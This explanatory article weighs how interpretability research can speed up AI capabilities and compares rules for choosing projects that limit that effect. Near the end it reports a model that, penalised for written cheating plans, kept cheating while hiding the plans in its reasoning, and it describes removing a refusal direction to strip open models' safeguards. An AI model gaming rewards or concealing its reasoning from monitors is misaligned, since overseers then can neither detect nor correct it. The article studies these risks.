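# Choosing interpretability research projects to limit capability spillover

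## What capability spillover is and how interpretability could cause it

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does by looking at what happens inside it. Engineers design the procedure that trains a neural network, but they don't write the resulting program, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the network produces the right outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work from the 1980s and earlier that had nothing to do with safety. Many researchers now work on it because they hope it will expose dangers that tests of outward behaviour miss, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

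Some people worry that interpretability research will also advance AI capabilities, because understanding a system tends to help whoever wants to build a stronger one. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a 2023 forum post, argues that the research can raise the risk from AI by making better capabilities easier to reach. Since about 2022, researchers have proposed rules for choosing projects that keep this effect small.

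### What the research produces

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out a circuit in a toy model, a very small network trained on a simple task so that they could analyse it completely. They had trained it to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network turned each number into an angle and added by rotation.

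A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, to detect whether they contain some piece of information. Early probing studies tested, for instance, whether a probe could recover a sentence's length from a single layer's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

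Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes an example from Venhoff and colleagues. They contrasted average activations to find a direction associated with backtracking, which is when the model gives up a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding that direction during a run made the model more likely to correct itself.

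The remaining product is general insight, meaning findings about how a whole class of networks learns or computes. Superposition is the best-known candidate. The idea is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by storing them as nearly perpendicular directions in the space of its activations. This would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and it gave researchers a reason to build sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that separate the mixed features.

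### Spillover and differential progress

Capability spillover occurs when safety research unintentionally helps make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call it a capabilities externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and explain it with three imaginary models. A researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety measure can produce model B, which scores higher on safety and no higher on general capability, or model C, which scores higher on both. B is clearly an improvement on A, but C is harder to judge because a more intelligent model avoids some failures and can also do more damage.

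Their main advice is to improve the balance between safety and capability. This amounts to differential progress, which advances safety more than capability. They present avoiding capability gains altogether only as the more cautious option, and there is good reason not to make it the standard.

Take two projects, with invented numbers. The first would add 2 units of safety and 0.1 units of capability; the second would add 10 units of safety and 2 of capability. A rule of zero spillover rejects both, and it would happily pass a project that achieved nothing. Judged by the ratio of safety to capability, the first project wins, 20 to 5. Judged by the difference, the answer depends on how much harm a unit of capability does. Let ΔS be the safety gain, ΔC the capability gain and λ the harm per unit of capability, so that a project's net value is

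ΔS − λΔC.

If λ is 1, the second project is worth 8 and the first is worth 1.9. If λ is 5, the second is worth 0 and the first is worth 1.5. The two are worth the same when λ is about 4.2. So two people who agree on every fact about both projects can still choose differently if they use different values of λ.

Both gains should include only what the project adds beyond what would have happened anyway. If a capability team would have made the same discovery a month later, the spillover is only a month's head start.

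These quantities are hard to estimate for interpretability research. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure a safety score and a capability score side by side, and they show that this can be done for anomaly detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike those a model met in training. Image classifiers generally get better at this task as they become more accurate, yet some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy. Researchers can measure this because they can apply such a method to a model and score the result. A circuit analysis, however, often leaves the model unchanged. Any contribution it makes to capability may depend on other people using its ideas, and may appear, if at all, in a model that somebody else builds. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, another forum post, criticizes talk of this kind for reducing a great deal of complexity to single quantities,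 a criticism that also applies to the formula above.

### Three routes from interpretability to capability

In April 2023 alignment researchers who were debating whether to publish interpretability findings described three ways in which the findings could advance capability.

One way interpretability work could cause spillover is by directly revealing a change that makes models better. For example, a researcher might redesign a layer to make its contents easier to read and notice that the new version also trains faster. The participants knew of no such case at the time. The closest was an altered network component that made models more readable but very slightly reduced their performance.

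Zhang and colleagues describe later work that located the components most important for a model's calculations, froze most of the other parameters and trained only those components, which improved the model's results on computation. Other groups improved a model's handling of particular languages while updating less than 1% of its parameters. These improvements were intended, so they aren't spillover, but they show that knowing where a model does something can help researchers make it do that thing better. It is less clear how much this helps compared with ordinary methods. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering, and they concede that many lines of research still lack evidence that would be decisive for anyone whose priority is a better model.

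Interpretability research can also motivate other people's capability work. Suppose a paper explains how a transformer, the standard design for language models, copies a name from earlier in a text. An engineer elsewhere reads it, sees that a design that needs less compute lacks this ability, and adds a part that provides it. Something like this happened when the designers of the H3 architecture drew on Anthropic's account of induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The interpretability researchers do not have to do anything further, and may not hear of the result until it is published.

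Finally, interpretability can cause spillover by producing tools that speed up capability work. A team that wants a model to learn a concept normally trains the model, tests it, adjusts something and tries again. With a probe that reliably detects the concept, the team can identify unpromising runs early and stop them. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model's performance, have already been used to select training data. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics team that used them to remove bad demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

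Some of these routes are easier to detect than others. Researchers who have a direct insight can usually see it in their own results, and scrupulous researchers who borrow motivation from interpretability work will cite it. But a tool that saves an engineer two days a week may leave nothing in the public record, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that little spillover has occurred. Still, as the participants in 2023 pointed out, most advances in capability up to then had come from broad ideas and trial and error, with hardly any detailed knowledge of what networks do inside.

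### Better models as a stated aim

The word "unintended" in the definition of spillover refers only to the intentions of the person who did the research. Readers may have different intentions, and a growing share of researchers in the field want their results to make models better.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an agenda for the field, lists faster inference (running a trained model), better training, better selection of training data and more efficient architectures among the hoped-for benefits of interpretability. Zhang and colleagues include "Improve Capability" and "Improve Efficiency" as headings alongside "Improve Alignment". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls for using mechanistic findings to inform new training algorithms and architectures. Orgad and colleagues note that some researchers regard performance gains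 from interpretability as a dual-use problem, but argue for a framework that counts both safety and performance as successes.

At least one company has built its plans on the overlap. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, proposes using interpretability during training. For example, a model trained on sums written in pirate slang would normally get better at arithmetic and also start to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to break each training update into labelled parts so that a developer can keep the arithmetic and discard the slang. The company expects the same technique to let models learn from fewer examples and to give developers closer control over the values that models pick up. So far this is mostly a plan. Goodfire calls the pirate case a toy example, and its main early evidence is a method for reducing hallucinations (false statements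 that a model presents as fact) in which a probe supplies the reward during training.

The change since 2023 matters for choosing a project mainly because a safety researcher who publishes a general method today has colleagues reading it who are actively looking for ways to build better models with such methods. That shortens the second and third routes even if the researcher's intentions have not changed.

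### What to study, what to publish, whom to tell

Arguments about spillover often conflate decisions that researchers make at different times. Researchers first choose what to study, when they know least about what they will find. They decide what to publish later, once they have a result, and publishing is almost irreversible because nobody can remove an idea from the internet. They also decide how widely to share a finding, from a private draft for a few trusted colleagues to a specialist forum, a public preprint server or a large conference. The proportion of readers who care mainly about capability is likely to rise at each step.

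The 2023 debate was largely about the later decisions. One proposal was to share work with high capability potential only with a small number of trusted people and to publish the rest widely. A stricter version is research closure, where a group shares results only among members who have agreed not to use them for capability work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still lists how to communicate results with the least risk of misuse as an unsolved problem.

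A good argument about one of these decisions may not apply to another. Secrecy deprives researchers of criticism, keeps newcomers out and makes academic careers difficult. Those are reasons to publish, but they don't show that a project with high spillover was a sensible choice in the first place. A group that could really keep its results secret, however, might reasonably take on work that would be reckless for a university laboratory. Several participants in the debate thought project selection was the more important decision, because they believed that research too harmful to publish usually had a better alternative. Choosing a different project at the start avoids the problems of secrecy, but it gives up whatever the abandoned project would have taught about safety.

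### The selection rules and what divides people over them

A selection rule is a rule of thumb for deciding, before the work is done, which research project to take up. Four have had most of the attention:

- Study small models, or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, because findings about them should give less help to the developers of the most capable systems.
- Build diagnostic tools, which detect or locate a property in a given model, in preference to seeking general insights about how networks learn.
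- Aim at behaviour that matters to safety and has little commercial use, such as deception.
- Screen each project before it starts, and its results before they go out, for likely uses in capability work.

Whether this advice is good depends partly on how closely safety value and spillover go together. If every tool helps capability researchers exactly as much as it helps safety researchers, choosing among tools cannot improve the ratio of safety value to spillover, and the rules only steer people toward weaker work. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned in 2023 that success in interpretability may make it dangerous. Anomaly detection shows that safety value and spillover do not always increase together in at least one area of safety research, though it is a much narrower problem than explaining how a language model thinks.

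People also disagree about how well spillover can be predicted. Researchers have to apply a selection rule before they have any results, and a few findings probably account for most of the effect, good or bad. Five harmless papers are therefore weak evidence that a sixth will be harmless. The more spillover depends on rare surprises, the less a rule based on project type can limit it.

The choice of project also depends on λ, the weight a researcher gives to each extra unit of capability. A researcher who believes that nobody will detect a deceptive model without examining its internals will accept a lot of spillover to get the tools sooner, especially if laboratories with far larger budgets are advancing capability anyway. A researcher who thinks that safety research is already short of time will set λ much higher, and may turn down a project that the first would start.

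## Choosing small, open or toy models

A researcher who weighs capability spillover heavily can often study a question in a smaller or older model instead of abandoning it. The answer should then be less useful to anyone building the next frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time).

Two arguments support choosing small, open or toy models to limit capability spillover. First, a finding about a system far behind the frontier may concern a problem that frontier developers have already solved, or a component that their models no longer contain. Second, a careful account of how one network does one task may not apply to anything else.

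Neel Nanda relied on both in 2022, when another researcher suggested that his analysis of the modular-addition network might improve capabilities in the long run. Nanda answered that this kind of interpretability work worried him least because it dealt with toy models and puzzles about deep learning, far from the state of the art. He expected any advances to come indirectly. The work might contribute to a general science of deep learning that later suggests better designs, or it might attract people to the field, some of whom would go on to improve capabilities. He thought such effects were extremely hard to model, and he rated the safety benefit of the work as minor to moderate. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, from Convergence Analysis, used the same project as its example of research too niche to have direct applications, but added that better general techniques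 and understanding can have unforeseen uses.

### The modular-addition project

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to explain grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. A network that groks first memorises its training examples while doing badly on all others, then much later starts to get the others right. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it needed around 10,000 passes through the training data before it could do the rest.

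The method of adding by rotation, which they recovered from the network's weights and activations, has four steps:

1. The network turns each input a into the sine and cosine of wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places the number on a circle.
2. It combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The result is the angle for the sum. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so 120 and 7 land in the same place.
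3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct.
4. It adds up these scores for five different values of k. With a single k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, but they are different wrong answers for each k, so the total singles out the right one.

The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they deleted the other 95%. They also used the algorithm to track how the network learned. The circular method developed gradually while the network was still failing on new pairs. Accuracy rose suddenly later, when weight decay (a pressure during training towards smaller weights) removed the memorised answers.

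Nobody needs a neural network to add modulo 113, so the algorithm has no obvious commercial use. It doesn't even carry over unchanged to modular multiplication. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up, describes the Fourier method as specific to modular addition. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had suggested that networks solve it in a different and much messier way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the use of a mathematical transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, the paper shows that a network turned multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms, the modular counterpart of ordinary logarithms.

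The account of training is less specific. The researcher who had questioned Nanda thought the grokking result could help explain how networks come to generalise quickly, and that other people could then modify training so that models learn faster. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) attempts something close to this. It uses the circular representation to design networks that have less freedom to memorise and so should skip the long memorising phase. Nanda's critic correctly guessed the direction this work would take, but the paper's tasks are modular addition and multiplication, which is a long way from making a language model cheaper to train.

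### Size, openness and distance from the frontier

The rule of choosing small, open or toy models combines three properties: few parameters, public weights and distance from the frontier. GPT-2 had all three in 2022, so researchers who studied it then had little reason to ask which one was limiting the spillover.

The main argument for studying small, open or toy models is that a developer gains little from learning about a system worse than the one it already has. Small size limits spillover only if the finding depends on size, and public weights don't limit it at all, since anyone who reads the paper can download the same model and apply the result.

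Choosing an open model no longer guarantees working far behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure favors open models, because Epoch treats an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to achieve the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a later estimate, for October 2026,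 that puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

Even half a year is short for this purpose, since a safety researcher may easily spend that long on a single project. Choosing a small model doesn't add much time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

Open-weight models are no longer necessarily small. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described work on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Goodfire recorded 3 billion activations from one layer overnight, trained a sparse autoencoder on them, and used the resulting features to steer the model's chain of thought as the model produced it. Goodfire points out that Anthropic had developed the basic technique three years earlier on a one-layer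 transformer with 512 neurons.

Kimi K2 Thinking is as large as frontier models but less capable. Epoch AI scores it at 145.6, 11 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released six days before Goodfire's post. A researcher who wants to limit spillover should therefore look at how far a model's abilities are from the frontier rather than at its parameter count or licence.

### The sealed laboratory

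In 2023 Nicholas Kross used a thought experiment to argue that no choice of model lets an interpretability researcher avoid capability spillover. Kross imagined a laboratory that does only interpretability, where staff can read all public research but can't release anything they learn, and asked whether someone working there speeds up capability research.

The risk of advancing capability depends first on which models the laboratory has. If it can train models comparable in size to the leading ones, Kross expects it to advance capability. If it can only examine existing models, it can't make progress by scaling them up, but Kross thinks it still creates knowledge that would speed up development, either internally or through trusted partners. To be safe, the laboratory therefore has to avoid the newest models, even though people rely on them and they are the most likely to be dangerous and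 deceptive. Toy models could be useless to study because they are easy to interpret at a glance.

Relaxing the laboratory's secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If the laboratory releases nothing, no developer can use its results to make a model safer. Kross expects that if it shares the results with a few leading developers, they will use them mainly to make their models more capable. If it publishes the results, every other developer can do the same.

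The step about existing models breaks the terms of the experiment because Kross lets the sealed laboratory share results with partners. Knowledge that stays inside the laboratory can't speed up work outside it. The claim about training new models is more convincing, because a powerful model is a new capability even if few people know about it.

The claim about toy models is wrong as it stands. Five researchers needed Fourier analysis and four lines of evidence to establish how a one-layer network adds modulo 113, and others misread how such networks multiply. A better objection is that toy models lack the behaviour that worries people, such as deception. That is a serious limitation, but it applies only to toys. Kross overlooks the large range of models between toys and the newest systems, many of which hold conversations, refuse requests and get facts wrong.

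The last step assumes that developers will use what they receive for capability and neglect its safety uses. Some will surely do both, and the outcome then depends on how much capability and safety each gain. Kross also conceded that interpretability work at the time often seemed to be ignored or not very useful in practice, which counts against the claim that it was dangerous. It remains an empirical question whether any models are far enough from the frontier to limit spillover, yet similar enough to frontier models to teach us something about them.

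### What carries over from small models to large ones

Several groups have tested whether a direction found in one model works in another. They usually run the same text through both models, fit a simple map from the first model's activations to the second's, and apply that map to the direction.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, found that steering directions from small models could keep their effect in larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering Llama3-8B with directions from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the effects mostly showed similar trends to the originals. Results were more uneven in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), where directions that made Gemma-2-2B answer in a given language worked well in the 9-billion-parameter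 version for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 open models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tried all 110 ordered pairs of source and target models. One of their tools was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Another was a correctness direction, built from 50 labelled questions and used to pick the best of several candidate answers. They measured recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own direction that the imported direction reproduced.

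| Imported direction | Map fitted on ordinary questions | Same, plus unlabelled prompts like those the direction is used on | Map fitted on mathematics problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 54% | 102% | 2% |
| Correctness, science questions (ARC) | 16% | 88% | −66% |
| Correctness, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 77% | 98% | 15% |

A negative figure means that the model picked worse answers with the imported direction than without it. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. With the better map, differences in model size hardly mattered for refusal. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B steered Llama-3.1-70B at 101% of the strength of the larger model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to improve the map. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failures to the map's training data. A linear map can carry a direction reliably only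 if its training data varies along that direction, and mathematics problems contain hardly any requests that a model would refuse.

Other results did not carry over as well between models. The refusal direction worked halfway through the layers in most of the models but only at three-quarters depth in Qwen2.5-72B, so the location of a mechanism in one model can mislead a researcher about its location in another. Some effects are also absent from the smallest models. On the science questions, Llama-3.2-1B's own correctness direction lowered accuracy from 37% to 34%, whereas Qwen2.5-72B's raised it from 58% to 93%, so someone who had looked only at the 1-billion-parameter model would have concluded that the direction was useless.

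Earlier results from 2026 were weaker. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal tested 20 pairs drawn from five models. Imported directions succeeded in 71.0% of cases, against 68.0% for the target's own directions and 65.7% at baseline, but the advantage was not statistically significant. A study by Syed, which Armstrong and colleagues cite, is more worrying for safety research. Syed carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that it changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. A better map might fix this, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test misalignment. They also didn't test circuits or sparse-autoencoder features, and their largest model is far smaller than Kimi K2 Thinking.

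There is good evidence that simple directions for familiar behaviours carry over from small open models to models up to 70 times larger. There is much less evidence of this for the detailed mechanisms that are the subject of much mechanistic interpretability research, or for the behaviours that safety researchers fear most.

### Whether safety findings carry over better than capability findings

Transfer weakens the case for the rule, because a finding that carries over to a larger model may bring its capability uses along. Suppose a finding from a small model has only a fraction t of the effect it would have had if it came from a frontier model. If the same fraction applies to safety and capability, the project's net value is

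t(ΔS − λΔC).

Since t is positive, multiplying a project's net value by it can't change the sign. A project with a safety gain of 10, a capability gain of 2 and a λ of 6 is worth −2 at the frontier and −1 on a small model where t is one half. Moving to a small model reduces the harm of a bad project and the benefit of a good one by the same proportion. The move can turn a bad project into a good one only if safety findings carry over better than capability findings.

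The results from Armstrong and colleagues give little sign of such a difference. Refusal is a safety behaviour and choosing more correct answers is closer to a capability, but both carried over well with suitable data. Capability researchers also work with small models, because trying out a training method on them takes little compute. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), for example, uses steering to train models of 1 to 4 billion parameters to reason better. With a steering vector trained on mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 33.5% of the problems in a coding benchmark within eight attempts, up from 30.5% without the vector. This is transfer between subjects within one model, so it doesn't show whether the gain would hold in a model a hundred times the size. Still, researchers can't assume that small models are useless for capability work.

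There are better reasons to think that these findings have little capability value in absolute terms. A developer benefits only if a finding improves on what it can already do. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that importing the correctness direction for science questions is worth about as much as 25 labelled questions in the target model, which a frontier developer can easily obtain. Importing the refusal direction saves even less, because 16 prompts of each kind are enough to find an almost equally good direction in the target model itself.

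Some safety findings about open models are useful even if they don't transfer to other models, because people use open models and their safeguards matter. When Armstrong and colleagues removed an imported refusal direction from their target models, an automatic safety filter flagged 33% to 54% of the answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, depending on the map used to import the direction, compared with 6% to 8% before. This is relevant to anyone deciding whether to rely on an open model's refusals, even if it holds for no closed model. The finding also helps people who want to remove the refusals, but they would be misusing a capability the model already has. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone with access to a model's activations could find the direction there anyway.

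### What only small and open models allow

Mechanistic interpretability requires access to a model's activations, and often to its weights. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface normally provide neither, so researchers outside those companies can do this work only on open models.

Researchers outside frontier laboratories can do considerably more than they once could. Armstrong and colleagues, at the University of Houston, ran their entire study on two graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and repeated the main experiments with five random seeds. Nanda and four colleagues explained how a toy model does modular addition, and three of the five were independent researchers. The team put its code online and found broadly consistent results with other numbers of layers and other prime numbers. Toy models are especially good for this kind of checking because a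 critic can retrain the whole network, which nobody outside a frontier laboratory can do with a frontier model.

Public tools make this research even easier. Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to speed up outside research, and Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features, now supports the one for the 70B model. These releases also make capability work on the same models easier. Goodfire has defended such releases by arguing that the underlying model did not seem capable enough to add meaningfully to risks such as biological misuse or persuasion. That argument depends on the model's capabilities, so it has to be made again for each new model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly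 $1,000 each.

An independent researcher loses little by keeping to small or open models, since she has no closed model to give up. She can still limit spillover by choosing an older open model over the newest one, if the older model shows the behaviour she wants to study. Teams inside frontier laboratories give up more, because they could be studying the systems their employers are about to release. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards current models. If a frontier team keeps to small models, it loses evidence that nobody outside the laboratory can supply, while its colleagues who work on capabilities go on studying the large ones anyway.

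## Choosing diagnostic tools over general insights

A team that has to study a current model can still limit spillover by choosing what kind of result to look for. In 2023 the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan compared the risks of different interpretability findings. They were most worried about foundational insights, which can lead to major changes in how developers design or train models. They considered detection methods such as probes less risky because these usually have no major implications. They saw very little risk in work that adds evidence for an earlier finding, such as a paper describing one more circuit.

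Hobbhahn and Chan meant this as tentative advice on what to publish. It also works for choosing projects, since researchers usually know at the start whether they are building a detector or looking for a general law. Superposition was their example of a subject where a general law could do a lot of good and a lot of harm. A breakthrough could greatly improve our understanding of what language models compute, but could also lead to designs that cut the computation a transformer needs by a factor of ten. A probe that detects deception in one model would not help engineers make a comparable efficiency gain.

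The advice about circuits applies only to studies that repeat earlier analyses. Induction heads are also a circuit, and engineers borrowed the idea because it described transformers in general.

### Why a probe's output is local

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, give a simple example of how to build a probe. They took 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, ran them through a model, and recorded the activations at one layer, h, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe consists of a list of weights, w, one for each number in h, and a constant, b. Its score for a token is

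z = w · h + b.

Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until z is positive for tokens from harmful answers and negative for the rest. The model doesn't change. Afterwards the researchers can compute z for new text and raise an alarm when z is high.

The weights correspond to positions in the activations of one layer of one model. A model trained separately will store the same information along different directions, and its activations may have a different length, which would make the score impossible to compute. The weights also don't show why the model came to represent harm in this way, or how to build a model that learns faster.

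However, anyone with labelled examples can use the same method to fit a probe for another property in another model, and Armstrong and colleagues showed that some directions carry over between models with a suitable map. So the case for diagnostic tools is strongest when a project applies an established method to a new safety question, because a better kind of probe would also be available to every capability team.

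### Kross's contrary rule

Nicholas Kross, who devised the sealed-laboratory thought experiment, judged projects by whether they increase human control. Kross considered research dangerous if it shows more clearly how a model thinks without providing a reliable way to change it, and less dangerous if it forms part of a steering mechanism.

This advice ranks some pairs of projects in the opposite order from Hobbhahn and Chan's. Suppose one team wants to build a probe that detects deception in a particular model but can't correct it. Another wants to try John Wentworth's idea, which Kross discusses, of finding the part of a network that does general-purpose search and changing its target to what people want. Hobbhahn and Chan's reasoning favours the probe, because Wentworth's approach would require a foundational discovery about how networks plan. Kross favours Wentworth's approach and expects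 it to be quite safe if networks contain such a part.

| Project | By Hobbhahn and Chan's reasoning | By Kross's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for deception in one model, with no means of correcting it | Low risk | Dangerous |
| One more circuit in an existing model | Very low risk | Dangerous |
| Finding and redirecting a network's search component | High risk | Less dangerous |
| Finding that makes powerful models cheaper to train | High risk | Dangerous |

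Hobbhahn and Chan assume that the harm comes from ideas that other people can reuse in designing or training models, and that a detector contains few such ideas. Kross assumes that people will mostly use knowledge of a model's thinking to make the model more capable unless that knowledge comes with a way to control it, and that they will use the control for safety.

Kross is right that detecting a fault doesn't fix it. A tool that exposes shallow faults can also make operators too confident that there are no deeper ones. But the lack of a fix only reduces a project's safety benefit and doesn't increase capabilities. A developer who learns that a model is deceptive can still decide not to release it.

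The assumption about steering is weaker, because whoever steers a model chooses what to steer it toward. Researchers have already used steering to train small models to write better code. In a 2023 comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's advice, Neel Nanda said he expected that using interpretability to guide training from human feedback could easily improve both capability and alignment, though he still wanted people to try it. Kross's rule is therefore more useful as a reminder to ask what a safety team will do with a diagnosis than for predicting spillover.

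### Explanations for people and explanations for AI systems

A related proposal is to prefer explanations meant for humans over those meant for AI systems. A person has to read and understand an explanation before deciding what to do about it, which is slow and gives them a chance to notice a danger. Software can act on a machine-readable explanation at every step of training without anyone looking.

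Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, has proposed a system in which a language model with a written constitution would monitor what another model was about to learn from each training example and select which lessons to keep. The training procedure would then rely on the explanation of each lesson.

It is hard to separate explanations meant for people from those AI systems can use, though. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe individual neurons in GPT-2 in English so that people could read the descriptions, but language models can read them too. People also can't work through the billions of activations that researchers now collect from a single model. McGrath expects the most thorough checks of finished models to come from AI agents that are given plenty of time to do interpretability research, and a ban on AI readers would exclude those checks. A better test is whether an explanation feeds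 back into training, since an AI system that reads explanations to audit a finished model does much the same job as a human auditor.

### A detector becomes a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026) showed how easily a detector can cross that line. The team, at Goodfire, aimed to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters.

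Checking facts during training is expensive. A judge has to find each claim in a long answer, search the web and decide whether the claim is true. Prasad and colleagues paid for this once. They used a set of about 20,000 questions in subjects such as biology, law and history, had Gemma answer, and had the larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro check the answers with web search. They then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's verdicts:

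- One finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
- One estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- One judges whether a retraction properly withdraws a false claim.
- One judges whether a correction replaces it with a true one.

These probes are somewhat more complex than linear ones because they must combine activations from a whole passage. Given a false claim and a true claim from held-out data, the second probe rated the false one as more suspect 94% of the time.

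Prasad and colleagues then trained Gemma with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's well-rewarded responses more likely. Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to choose in a separate exchange whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and then write any retraction or correction. A frozen copy of the original Gemma read the result, and the matching probe scored that copy's activations. The researchers multiplied this score by the original model's ratings of legibility and relevance, so that Gemma could not earn rewards with gibberish. They estimate that the rewards for the first 300 of the 360 training steps cost $3,818 in computing, compared with $344,064 if Gemini had judged every response.

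Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of that reduction depends on a monitor and reward probes that run while the model answers questions. When the monitor flags a claim, the model writes 32 responses, and the probes help pick the best one to insert into the answer before the model continues. Of the 58 percentage points, 13 came from fixing or withdrawing individual claims. Another 35 came from the effect of those insertions on the rest of the answer, since the model makes fewer errors after correcting one. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The same monitor and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by roughly 30%.

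General performance barely changed. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and no other score changed by more than a point. The accompanying web page, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, describes this as no degradation, which is slightly generous. Without the inserted corrections, the model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't simply become evasive. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the same error could affect both, although Prasad and colleagues also audited the labels by hand.

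Under the test Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, this looks like a safety gain with no capability gain. But the test covers only the trained model, and the method has other uses. It makes supervision cheap for the many tasks developers have no automatic way to check. Prasad and colleagues suggest using it to make a model's code and reasoning less verbose without hurting performance. This would make the model cheaper to run, using a probe that would look harmless as a diagnostic tool.

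Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how readily a frontier laboratory could adopt the method. Some thought that the laboratories' training systems are so finely tuned that nobody would add probes without expecting a large gain. Others estimated that adding them would take a few days, since the probe needs very little computing and its score can be added to the other rewards. They also argued that a reward model, which laboratories have long used, is more or less a probe on a network's last layer. If they are right, a detector stays out of training only if the developer decides not to use it there.

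### Intentional design and the objection to it

Goodfire used the pirate sums to illustrate a broader plan, which McGrath calls intentional design. He argues that models learn unintended lessons from every dataset, but developers currently see what a model has learned only after training it. He cites work by Owain Evans's group on emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely. Developers try to anticipate such effects and dilute them with more varied data. McGrath would rather filter out the unintended lessons as they arise. He also argues that a written comment from an expert contains far more information than a single score, and that developers could use interpretability to translate the comment into changes in particular parts of the network.

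Critics answer that training against a detector ruins it. Training rewards whatever lowers the detector's score, and the model can do that by changing its behaviour or by representing the same behaviour in a way the detector misses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this sort of training "the most forbidden technique". Nathan Labenz raised the objection with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. He cited an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model when its written reasoning contained plans to cheat on its tasks. Cheating fell at first and then returned, but the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning.

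Many safety researchers also want to keep interpretability as a test set, a check that isn't used in training and so gives independent evidence about the finished model. Some also worry that if developers use selective training to block the unwanted lessons they can identify, the pressure to learn those lessons will move into parts of the network that nobody understands.

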